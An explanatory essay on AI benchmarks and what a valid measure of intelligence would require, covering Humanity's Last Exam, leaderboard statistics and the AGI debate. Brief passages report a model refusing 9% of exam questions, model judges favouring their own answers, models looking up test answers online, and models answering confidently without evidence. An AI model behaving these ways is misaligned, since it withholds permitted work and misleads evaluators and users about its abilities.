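# Are AI benchmarks adequate measures of intelligence, and what would a better measure require?

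## What benchmarks are and what it takes to measure something

In artificial intelligence, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks for language models (the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude) consist of questions with known answers, and the score is the percentage that a model gets right. Others have the model repair software, operate a computer or play unfamiliar games. AI companies publish benchmark scores with nearly every new model, and testing firms keep public rankings. People disagree about whether the scores measure intelligence, and they were already arguing about how to test machines for intelligence before these benchmarks existed.

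### From Turing's game to shared test sets

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a game. He thought the question was too vague to answer because nobody could define "machine" or "think" clearly. In the party version of the game, an interrogator exchanges written notes with a man and a woman in other rooms and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. A judge can settle that question by looking at behaviour, without any theory of thought.

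Machine learning researchers later took the same step, using an answer key in place of Turing's interrogator. From the late 1980s, US government programmes in speech recognition had rival groups run their systems on the same recordings and compared the error rates. The ImageNet contest of the 2010s did much the same for recognising objects in photographs. This made results easy to check and compare, but also narrower, because an answer key can't cover everything an interrogator might ask.

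### One question, from prompt to score

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a good example because its makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, published how nearly all of it works. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects. Nearly 1,000 academics and other specialists wrote them, attracted by a $500,000 prize pool and the offer of co-authorship. One sample question is about hummingbirds, which have a small oval bone on each side of the tail, embedded in the sheet of tendon where a tail muscle attaches. The test-taker must answer with the number of paired tendons this bone supports.

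Contributors submitted each question with a reference answer and a written solution, and HLE's software tried it on models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with one exact answer, like the hummingbird one, went forward only if every model got it wrong. About 70,000 attempts produced some 13,000 questions that stumped the models, and reviewers with graduate degrees chose from those. The reviewers did not have to verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes, which let some disputable answers through. After experts later audited a sample, the organisers estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the public questions.

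Now a new model sits the exam. It receives the hummingbird question with a standing instruction to give an explanation, an answer, and a confidence between 0% and 100%. It writes some avian anatomy, a number and a percentage. A second model, o3-mini, acts as judge. The judge receives the question, the response and the reference answer, under orders to pull out the final answer, to make no attempt at the problem itself, and to reply "yes" or "no" on whether the two answers match. (Phan and colleagues use a model here because one answer can take many forms. In their worked example, a formula in cotangents matches a reference answer in cosines.) The metric, accuracy, is then simple:

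accuracy = number of "yes" verdicts ÷ number of questions

The hummingbird question is one of 2,500, so it counts for 0.04 of a percentage point. The explanation earns no credit, so a model that guesses the right number scores the same as one that works through the anatomy. The organisers encouraged contributors to alter a question when a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, which makes lucky answers rarer but doesn't eliminate them. They scored the models' stated confidence separately. A well-calibrated model is right half the time when it states 50% confidence. The first eight models tested had calibration errors of 73% to 89%, mostly because they gave wrong answers with high confidence.

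Benchmark scores also depend on the harness, the software around a model during a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and can do. According to notes on an Anthropic model card, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, Claude Mythos Preview scored 56.8% on HLE with no tools and 64.7% when the harness supplied web search and code execution. Because a model with web search could find online discussions of HLE's questions, the testers blocked known pages, had another model check every transcript for looked-up answers, and re-marked the confirmed cases as wrong.

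A benchmark also needs a rule for scoring refusals. Claude Fable 5 declined 9% of HLE's questions, and *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how the model's standing on several tests fell when testers counted refusals as failures instead of passing those questions to an older model.

### Ranking, tracking and claiming intelligence

The scores end up on a leaderboard, a public table of systems in order, and ranking is the most modest thing anyone does with them. It still takes some care. In Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* (2025), a model's rank is one plus the number of models that are significantly better, where "significantly" means that the bottom of one model's 95% confidence interval lies above the top of the other's. Compare that with the raw order in Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a leaderboard from an independent testing firm. In October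 2026 it had Claude Opus 5.5 first at 61.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 second at 59.1%. The firm uses HLE's 2,158 text-only questions, so if they count as a random sample of possible questions, the margin of error near 60% is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 2,158) ≈ 0.021

or about two points either way. The intervals overlap, and under Scale AI's rule the two models would share first place.

Tracking progress over years is harder because the tests keep changing. Artificial Analysis now publishes two separate indexes, as the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* explains. The Intelligence Index ranks current models, while the new Progress Index places the major language models since November 2022 on one continuous scale. Rankings also depend heavily on which tests an index includes and how it weights them. In October 2026 the firm rebuilt the Intelligence Index,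 moving 60% of the weight to private test sets or hidden answers and giving more weight to practical, multi-step work. Although the models had not changed, the lead of the best closed model over the best open one (a model whose developer releases its weights for anyone to run) went from 3 points to 12.

Most of the dispute is about a third use, the claim that a high score shows a system is intelligent. General intelligence here means ability across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones, though authors draw the line in different places. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might look back on the model as the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). At launch, OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how efficiently a system learns to navigate unfamiliar puzzle environments. Live Science's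 *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that this score depended on a special harness, and that Astra scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard one. The organisers of ARC-AGI-3 added that even a perfect score would not prove AGI, because closed puzzles lack the open-endedness of the real world.

Phan and colleagues, who made HLE, are just as careful. They write that high accuracy would show expert-level performance on closed questions but would not by itself suggest AGI. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter go further in *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (University of Sydney, 2026). They argue that a bar exam predicts who will be a competent lawyer because the understanding humans need to pass it carries over to the job, whereas for an AI system the exam measures only performance on the exam. Their point about AI systems is a strong empirical claim, since it implies that the scores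 carry no information about how well a system does other work.

Other people judge AI without benchmarks. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, a post in the newsletter One Useful Thing, defines AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. The post tests Claude Fable 5.2 on odd jobs, such as turning a tiny keyboard into a game console and launching a business, and concludes that the model is "almost" AGI.

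### How fast a test wears out

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish between them. HLE was created in response to saturation. By early 2025 the best models scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge that had once been difficult. The table below shows how scores on HLE have changed. Different testers produced them with different harnesses, so only the large changes mean much. The figure for deep research, an OpenAI system that searches the web before it answers, is from Fortune's *OpenAI’s deep research can complete 26% of Humanity* (2025). The December 2025 score is the developer's own, as collected by Buntz (2025) in *How GPT-5.2 stacks up against Gemini 3.0 and Claude Opus 4.5*, and the February 2026 score is from Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026).

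| Date | System | HLE score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | GPT-4o | 2.7% | Phan and colleagues |
| Early 2025 | o1 | 8.0% | Phan and colleagues |
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 26% | Fortune |
| December 2025 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 41.0% | Buntz |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | Live Science |
| August 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 55.5% | Artificial Analysis |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 61.4% | Artificial Analysis |

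Phan and colleagues thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025, but it took a few months longer.

The lowest scores in the table make the climb look a little larger than it was. GPT-4o and o1 were among the models that screened the questions, so the exam left out most of the questions they could answer. A model that wasn't used for screening would tend to score higher even if it were no better. This may explain some of the 13.4% that o3-mini, which was not a screener, got on the text questions in the first round of tests. Phan and colleagues also warn against reading much into small changes near zero. But a rise from 8% to 61% is far too large for these effects to explain.

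High scores on HLE are also hard to interpret. Human experts score around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science. Experts dispute roughly one answer in seven, so a model that scored 95% would be agreeing with some doubtful answers. Models have not saturated HLE yet, but they probably have less room to improve than the gap between their scores and 100%.

### What measurement requires

Saturation is easy to spot on a chart, but it is much harder to tell whether a test measures what its makers intended. The history of temperature, which the historian and philosopher of science Hasok Chang tells in *Inventing Temperature* (2004), shows why. Physicists had to build thermometers they could trust without a trusted thermometer to check them against.

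The people who developed thermometers needed a real quantity to measure. People could feel that some things were hotter than others, and the ordering was consistent enough to suggest a single underlying property, although they did not distinguish heat from temperature until the eighteenth century. The developers also needed an instrument that responds to that quantity and, as far as possible, to nothing else. Early instruments with a column of liquid open to the air failed to meet this requirement because the column moved with atmospheric pressure as well as temperature.

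Instrument makers next needed a scale, which required fixed points. The boiling point of water was not fully fixed, because the temperature of boiling water varies with the air pressure and even with the vessel. In 1777 a committee of the Royal Society recommended using the steam instead. Measuring between the fixed points was a bigger problem. If thermometers filled with mercury, alcohol and water are each marked 0 at freezing and 100 at boiling, and the space between is divided evenly, they agree at both ends but not in the middle. When the mercury reads 50, the alcohol reads about 44 and the water about 26.

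Chang describes a general problem in measurement. An experimenter wants to know X, the temperature, but can observe only Y, the height of a liquid. Inferring X from Y requires a rule, X = f(Y). But testing that rule requires known values of X, which the experimenter doesn't have.

The French physicist Victor Regnault partly solved this problem in the 1840s. He reasoned that thermometers of a sound type should at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities agreed closely, so Regnault preferred air. His test could rule out a type of thermometer but couldn't prove one correct. Later William Thomson (Lord Kelvin) defined temperature through the theory of heat, and physicists corrected their instruments to match. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration.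 People start with an imperfect standard, such as touch, use it to build a better one, such as the thermometer, and then use the better one to correct the first.

AI testing faces the same demands. The counterpart of temperature is a construct, an ability or trait that a test is meant to measure but that nobody can observe directly, such as reasoning. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct its makers say it measures. Whether intelligence is one construct or several is an open question. Part of the evidence is the general factor, a single statistical variable that accounts for much of the correlation between scores on different tests. This factor describes a pattern in the scores but does not identify its cause.

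Contamination is the presence of test questions, or close copies of them, in a model's training data. It can raise a model's score without improving its ability, just as air pressure can move an open column of liquid without a change in temperature. Phan and colleagues hold back a private set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) to detect contamination. A score of 60% on HLE does not mean twice the ability of 30%, because the spacing between scores depends on which questions the organisers accepted.

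Competence, the ability a system has, differs from performance, which is what it shows on a particular test. A system may perform below its competence because of a weak harness, or above it because of a lucky guess. Some researchers hope to assess competence through mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a trained neural network to explain how it produces its outputs. Others would ask the system for its reasons. The value of that approach depends on faithfulness, the degree to which the stated reasons match the process that produced the answer.

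AI developers train their models with the leaderboards in mind, and this is the one way the comparison with temperature fails, since water can't be trained to give a better reading.

Researchers hold six competing views on how to measure intelligence in AI. Some think benchmarks are good enough if people interpret them properly, while others want proof first that benchmarks measure what their makers claim. A third group would borrow the controlled experiments that psychologists run on infants and animals, and a fourth would measure how efficiently a system learns new things. A fifth would examine how a system produces its answers, and a sixth would test whether it can explain what it does. These groups disagree on four questions: whether there is one general ability to measure, whether benchmark scores predict performance on other tasks, whether researchers can understand a model's internal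 workings well enough to measure its intelligence, and whether anyone can trust a model's account of its own reasoning.

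## The view that benchmarks, read properly, are good enough

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks despite agreeing with most of what their critics say. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025) reviews the usual complaints: benchmarks narrow research, developers learn to exploit quirks in the data, and the scores mislead people, especially when used to compare machines with humans. Hardt accepts all of these complaints in a summary for the institute.

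Statisticians advise keeping a test set locked away, because people who can check their scores repeatedly end up fitting their models to the test. Machine learning researchers put their test sets online, and Hardt is puzzled that benchmarks worked anyway. Image recognition improved for nearly a decade while researchers competed on ImageNet. His explanation is that a benchmark can rank models correctly even when their scores mean little outside it.

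### An order that survives a change of test

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) tested existing models on newly collected photographs. Accuracy fell by 11% to 14%, but the models ranked in nearly the same order. This was only mildly reassuring, because the new photographs came from the same website and categories as the old ones, and the models had all trained on ImageNet.

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024), in *ImageNot*, made a more drastic change. They built a dataset the same size as ImageNet's main contest set but changed almost everything else. The ImageNet set has 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds, with about 1,000 pictures each, and people checked the labels. Salaudeen and Hardt chose 1,000 nouns that ImageNet lacks, such as "cleats" and "batter". They then used software to search more than five billion captioned web images for those whose captions best matched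 each noun's dictionary definition. Nobody checked the labels, and many were wrong.

Salaudeen and Hardt then took nine designs for image-recognition networks, from AlexNet, which set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to designs from the early 2020s. They trained all nine from scratch on the new pictures, whereas earlier studies had mostly reused networks already trained on ImageNet. They knew which order would make a good result, so they fixed an equal tuning budget for every network in advance to avoid adjusting a network until it ranked where they expected.

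The nine networks finished in exactly the same order as on ImageNet. Their accuracy was much lower: AlexNet went from 57% to about 40%, and the best network, EfficientNet V2, from 85% to about 60%. But the best network's lead over AlexNet, as a ratio, hardly changed:

0.85 ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.49 on ImageNet, and 0.60 ÷ 0.40 = 1.50 on ImageNot

An accuracy of 60% describes a network's performance on one particular set of images, but a ranking as the best of nine networks also holds on a very different set. The ranking was easier to preserve because the nine designs span a decade and many differ widely in accuracy. When Salaudeen and Hardt repeated the test on CIFAR-10, a much smaller set of tiny images, the error bars of the best networks overlapped, and the top two models on a current leaderboard may be just as hard to separate. They also warn against taking the result to show that benchmark scores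 are valid measures of what a model can do.

Bad labels also matter less for rankings than for scores. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes a proof that when annotators are unreliable, labelling many items once each is better than labelling fewer items repeatedly. This partly answers the concern about disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Wrong answers in the key distort every model's percentage but change the order much less, unless they favour one model.

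### Giving every model the same preparation

Salaudeen and Hardt could control what their networks learned from, but outsiders usually don't know what was in a language model's training data. Hardt gives this as the first limit on his own defence. A model may have practised thousands of problems like those on the test without seeing the test, so a search for contamination would find nothing. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) call this "training on the test task" and argue that it may explain why one family of models seems better than another. Hardt compares it to an exam for which only the weaker of two students has crammed.

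The remedy is to make everybody cram. Before the test, each model gets the same fine-tuning, a short round of extra training on examples of the task. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, did this with 61 models and 24 benchmarks, which meant producing 1,464 fine-tuned models. They then checked how well each pair of benchmarks agreed about the order of the models, using a statistic called Kendall's τ:

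τ = (pairs of models in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ between benchmarks rose from 0.52 without fine-tuning to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means that two typical benchmarks agreed on 76% of pairs of models before fine-tuning and 88% after. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Even for the two mathematics benchmarks, τ was only 0.55 before fine-tuning, and it rose to 0.84. Much of the disagreement between benchmarks therefore came from differences in how well the models had been prepared for the tests, not from differences in their underlying abilities.

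This is good evidence, but it covers only small models. None of the models had more than 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), some were as old as GPT-2, and most of the tests were multiple choice. Zhang and colleagues also dropped six benchmarks on which fine-tuning behaved oddly, for example by failing to improve more than a fifth of the models. Omitting them may have made the agreement look better than it is.

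The method is also hard to apply to the newest systems. It needs at least 1,000 training examples per benchmark, which can't easily be taken from a small expert-written exam, and permission to retrain the model, which developers of closed models may refuse. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) removes the need for a training set. Each model trains on a single example, then practises on the questions it will later be scored on. This made the rankings on the two mathematics benchmarks much more similar, but it still requires access to the model.

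Fine-tuning also turns the test into a measure of how good a model could become at a task. Somebody choosing a chatbot today wants to know how good it is now, and Zhang and colleagues recommend ordinary testing for that purpose.

### Weak judges and unstable totals

Hardt's second limit concerns marking. As models overtake the people who mark their work, testers increasingly use other models to do it, and model judges favour their own answers. Testers can correct for this by having experts mark a sample and measuring how far the judge's marks differ from theirs. But when the new model is at least as good as the judge, Hardt reports, even the best correction is worth no more than doubling the number of expert marks. A tester with 500 expert marks and unlimited model marks does no better than one with 1,000 expert marks. HLE avoids the worst of this because its judge can compare each answer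 with a reference answer, which doesn't exist for an essay or a research plan.

The third limit appears when testers combine many tasks into one ranking. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, treat this as an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. If model A beats model B on three of five tasks, A leads. Testers then add a weak model, C. Three tasks rank the models A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. If first place earns 2 points, second place 1 and last place 0, B now leads A by 7 points to 6, even though the order of A and B hasn't changed on any task.

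| Tasks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three tasks with the order A, B, C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Two tasks with the order B, C, A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 2 |

B now leads 7 to 6, although A still beats B on the same three tasks. On the other two, C now ranks between them, so B outscores A by two points on each task instead of one.

A better points system won't fix this in general. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can meet three modest conditions for every possible set of rankings: no single task dictates the result, a model that wins every task finishes ahead, and the order of two models depends only on how the tasks rank those two. Zhang and Hardt also found the problem in practice. Adding weaker models to the accuracy ranking of HELM, a large collection of language tasks, changed the order near the top.

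Averaging raw scores avoids Arrow's theorem but has a similar weakness. Suppose model A beats model B by 10 points on one task and loses by 6 on another, so that A is ahead on average. If someone replaces half of the first task's answer key with random answers, A's lead on that task shrinks to about 5 points and B moves ahead overall, even though neither model has changed and each still wins the same task.

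Zhang and Hardt found that, across 18 existing benchmarks, the more model rankings differed between tasks, the easier it was to change the combined ranking. They looked for the most disruptive changes they could make, so ordinary additions to a leaderboard probably affect the ranking less. Their finding is still a problem for measuring general intelligence, which requires varied tasks, because varied tasks make a single ranking unstable. Artificial Analysis widened the measured gap between the best closed and open models just by rebuilding its index.

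Hardt is therefore defending a narrower use of benchmarks than companies make of them. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports his current view that benchmarking is "fundamentally broken — but not unfixable".

### Judging machines as we judge people

Even a perfect ranking only shows which model is ahead. The best of nine models might still be unintelligent. In a 2026 essay in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields run from philosophy to machine learning, argue that today's language models already have general intelligence. Erika Johnson gives an account of the essay for the University of California, and the philosophy news site's post Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* has long extracts. The argument has four premises:

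1. A system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. It needs breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them.
2. Nobody should ask more of a machine than of a person. It need not be perfect, master every subject, work like a brain or outdo all humans.
3. People credit each other with general intelligence because of what they say and do. No single test settles the matter, but the evidence adds up, and the same kind of evidence should count for machines.
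4. Current language models behave in the required way.

For the fourth premise, Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. In a 2025 experiment, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they took the real humans for human. The expert tier includes gold-medal results in academic olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly anyone makes. Chen and colleagues place current models in the lower two tiers and see no reason to require the top one.

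Critics object that the first premise changes when challenged. In a comment on Daily Nous, Daniel Story points out that Chen and colleagues start with a definition that covers nearly everything humans can do, then call it bias to ask for tasks that involve a body. They can reply that Stephen Hawking lost almost all movement without becoming less intelligent, but then they need a narrower definition than the one they started with.

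The argument depends mostly on its third premise. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, also commenting on Daily Nous, objects that what a behaviour proves depends partly on what we know about its source. A shopper can recognise fruit at a glance, but not after learning that a factory has been making convincing fakes. Similarly, we know that a person answers with a human brain and that engineers built a language model to produce human-sounding text. Maudlin also uses the old example of a giant lookup table, which gives good answers without any intelligence. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, goes further and argues that the known mechanism of these models, statistical prediction of the next piece of text, is enough to explain what they do.

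Maudlin seems right that the same conversation is weaker evidence of intelligence in a machine that learned from billions of conversations than in a person who didn't. But weaker evidence can still accumulate, especially when the tasks are unlike anything in the training data. Vannacci's argument is less convincing, because "it predicts text" describes the task the network was trained to do but doesn't explain how the network does it. Bergen, one of the essay's authors, says nobody has a detailed account of how the abilities arose.

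Another objection concerns the choice of tasks, such as olympiad or PhD problems. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that performance on a set of tasks is only as general as the set, and that the people claiming success often choose the tasks. Independent testers can reduce this problem by writing new tasks after a model's release.

Hardt's findings raise a different problem for Chen and colleagues, whose tiers are absolute standards such as "expert level". Absolute scores do not carry over from one dataset to another, so a model that reaches expert level on one set of physics problems may fall short on the next, even if it is the best model on both. The argument therefore needs a wide margin over the human standard or many different tests, preferably both.

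### The reply, and how its facts have aged

Walter Quattrociocchi, Valerio Capraro and Gary Marcus answered Chen and colleagues' essay in *Nature*. In a longer version on Marcus's newsletter, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, they argue that Chen and colleagues confuse high scores with intelligence. They say the researchers who introduced the term "artificial general intelligence" meant flexible ability that carries over to new situations, whereas a benchmark isolates a narrow skill under controlled conditions, and developers can train for it. Marcus and his co-authors therefore expect a general intelligence to score highly, but they don't accept high scores as proof of one.

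Chen and colleagues can answer part of this objection fairly, since they never relied on one test and conversation is only their lowest tier. The main dispute is over whether models can handle new problems, and a lot of evidence on that has appeared in 2026.

Some of the evidence goes against the critics' claim that strong benchmark results often reveal little about performance on novel problems. The puzzles in the ARC-AGI series require a test-taker to work out unfamiliar rules, and *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) records scores for Claude Opus 4.6 of 93.0% on the first version and 68.8% on the second. GPT-6 Astra later scored well over half on the third version, even with the standard harness. It scored much higher with a special harness, which supports the critics on a smaller point, that a result can depend heavily on the set-up.

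Mathematics is harder for them to explain away. The reply concedes that models have solved some open problems, and later results are much more impressive. In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem about waves that had been open since 1991, as the company describes in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. A model can't have been trained on the answer to a problem that was still unsolved. The proof also falls in the top tier, which Chen and colleagues had not claimed the models had reached. It doesn't show that the models are equally flexible outside mathematics, where nobody can check answers so strictly.

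Some of the critics' economic evidence is out of date. They say that the best systems can reliably do only a small fraction of the tasks in a typical job, but they cite two analyses from 2023, which are far too old to describe current models. Tests on real work since then are a better guide. The critics also cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, which it is too early to check. Their claim that only a minority of firms see a real return still looks right. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, from August, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, and the share was flat. Defenders can reply that profits also depend on how firms use AI, and that we don't judge people's intelligence by their employers' earnings.

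Critics also cite an experiment on how language models judge news sources. The models often reached the same verdicts as people, but when the evidence was thin, people tended to hold back while the models answered confidently. Chen and colleagues respond to similar complaints about made-up facts by noting that humans have false memories and biases too. That is a reasonable defence against a demand for perfection, but it works less well here, because the people in the experiment did notice when they lacked evidence, and a benchmark that scores only the final verdict would have given the models the same credit as people.

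## The view that benchmarks must first be shown to measure what they claim

Hardt's defence covers rankings, and a ranking of models doesn't require a name for the ability being measured. But people who build benchmarks usually do name it, with a word such as "reasoning" or "understanding", and the public hears the name along with the score. Another group of critics thinks that before using such a name, the builders should show that the test has construct validity, meaning that it measures the ability they name.

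### Convenient questions under large names

*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) was the first full statement of this critique. The title comes from a Sesame Street book in which the Muppet Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. The rooms follow no system (there is a Carrot Room and a Tall Hall), and a door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. Raji and colleagues argue that researchers assemble benchmarks of "general" ability in much the same way.

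One of Raji and colleagues' two main examples is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a collection of language tasks from 2018. Its makers informally asked colleagues for suggestions, received 30, and cut the list mostly on practical grounds, such as licences, complicated formats and whether models still had room to improve. In all of the eight or nine remaining tasks, a model classifies a sentence or a pair of sentences. The makers did not choose the tasks to cover a theory of what understanding a language involves. The other example is ImageNet, whose makers took their categories almost entirely from WordNet, a database of English words that linguists had built for other purposes. About 45% of the pictures came from the United States and about 1% from China. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience". In January 2021 Microsoft nevertheless described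 a model's above-human score on SuperGLUE, the successor to GLUE, as a milestone "toward general AI".

Raji and colleagues also argue that no dataset can measure a general ability, because every dataset is finite and comes from a particular place and time. That seems too strong. An opinion poll is finite too, but it can still estimate public opinion in a country if the pollsters sample from a known population. GLUE's problem is that its makers had no such population of tasks. Without an account of what language understanding includes, nobody can tell whether nine tasks represent it. Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks for concrete, well-defined tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as analysing a system's errors or removing its components to see what each one contributes.

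In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed the field to check whether GLUE and ImageNet were unusually carelessly made. They searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024, for "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model", which left 2,189 papers. GPT-4o mini screened out the irrelevant ones, and 29 experts read the remaining 522. The experts kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered 21 questions about each.

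| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they were testing | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence or argument for construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35.2% |
| Chose questions partly for convenience | 27.0% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Chose questions only for convenience | 12.3% |

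Having a definition didn't always help, because 47.8% of the definitions were contested. The share of benchmarks with a widely agreed definition was therefore

0.782 × (1 − 0.478) ≈ 0.41

or about four in ten. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, conclude from this review that many benchmarks are "largely useless". The review doesn't go that far. A paper without an argument for validity may still describe a valid test, and the 53.4% with an argument may include some bad ones. The coding was also a matter of judgement: when second reviewers reread 46 of the papers, their agreement with the first reviewers was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. And since Bean and colleagues read only conference papers, they missed benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

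They make eight recommendations to people who build benchmarks:

1. Define the ability, and measure its components separately.
2. Measure that ability and nothing else. A model that reasons well but gets the answer format wrong should not look like a bad reasoner.
3. Choose questions that represent the whole range of the task.
4. Explain the limits of any data taken from older tests.
5. Prepare for contamination, for instance by holding back some questions.
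6. Use statistics to compare models.
7. Study the mistakes that models make.
8. Argue openly for construct validity.

The third recommendation is easy to break by accident. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its writers choose numbers that are easy to work with by hand. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how it would handle larger numbers. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K, a set of school word problems, a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics, but they question its use as a measure of logical reasoning.

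### From an olympiad score to "reasoning"

*Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) uses the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, to show that the evidence a claim needs depends on what is being claimed. Suppose a model solves 15 of 20 olympiad problems. One researcher concludes that it can also solve linear algebra problems from a textbook, and another concludes that it can reason. Both have the same evidence, but the second needs much more to support the conclusion. Psychologists sort this additional evidence into several kinds.

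Content validity is the extent to which a test covers the ability it is meant to measure. Olympiad problems are short and purely mathematical, include all the information needed, and have solutions that a judge can check. People also reason when they weigh conflicting witnesses, plan a journey or work out why a car won't start, often with some of the facts missing. An olympiad covers very little of this, so its content validity is good for competition mathematics but poor for reasoning in general.

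Criterion validity concerns an outcome that someone can measure independently. Researchers could give many models both the olympiad problems and the textbook problems, then check whether the models that do better on one set also do better on the other. Such a correlation would justify using olympiad scores to choose a model for linear algebra, even if nobody could define mathematical reasoning. The same method can't settle whether olympiad scores measure mathematical reasoning, because there is no agreed measure of reasoning to correlate them with.

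A researcher who wants to make the larger claim has to compare many tests instead. If the olympiad measures reasoning, its scores should correlate strongly with scores on other tests of reasoning, such as logic puzzles and legal arguments (convergent validity), and less with scores on tests of something else, such as recall of facts (discriminant validity). Convergent validity alone proves little, since olympiad and logic-puzzle scores might correlate only because larger models do better on both. If olympiad scores correlate just as strongly with scores on a trivia quiz, the researcher has no grounds for calling the shared ability "reasoning".

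This evidence supports a particular conclusion drawn from a score, and people may draw several conclusions from the same score. Salaudeen and colleagues quote Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955): "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences." The critique therefore applies to particular claims based on a benchmark, not to every use of it. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, is weak evidence of general reasoning, although developers have presented it as a test of "graduate-level reasoning". It is much better evidence that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, because experts wrote the questions and non-experts do much worse on them.

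### Correlations or causes

Psychologists disagree about what would show that a test measures reasoning. Cronbach and Meehl wanted researchers to place a construct such as reasoning in a "nomological network", a set of stated relations between constructs and things people can observe. These relations give the construct its meaning, and researchers test them one by one.

In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2026) describes what this would require of an AI test. Researchers would begin with a theory, and Freiesleben suggests the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities. It puts narrow tasks at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Olympiad problems would be one narrow task among many, alongside syllogisms and number sequences such as 1, 1, 2,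 3, 5, 8, 13. Researchers would check that independently written tests of each task agree, then combine the task scores into a score for reasoning. The nomological network also includes the predictions that reasoning should correlate with working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and should be unrelated to emotional intelligence. Researchers would test many models and compare the correlations with these predictions.

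A failed prediction is hard to interpret. Some studies suggest that language models reason well but have poor working memory, which a theory based on humans wouldn't predict. Either the tests are bad or the theory doesn't fit machines, and researchers can't tell which from the correlations. Freiesleben would usually blame the benchmarks first, because their design is still immature. That is reasonable now, but researchers who always blamed the benchmarks could protect the theory from any evidence.

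A network can also be circular. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (Sühr, Dorner and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical benchmark called IntelliBench. Its makers say it measures general intelligence, citing as evidence that models with high scores on other intelligence benchmarks also score highly on this one. But if the other benchmarks don't measure intelligence, the agreement counts against IntelliBench. All of them might be tracking the amount of computing used to train each model. A useful network therefore needs some predictions about things other than benchmark scores, and those predictions should be ones that would probably fail if the theory were wrong.

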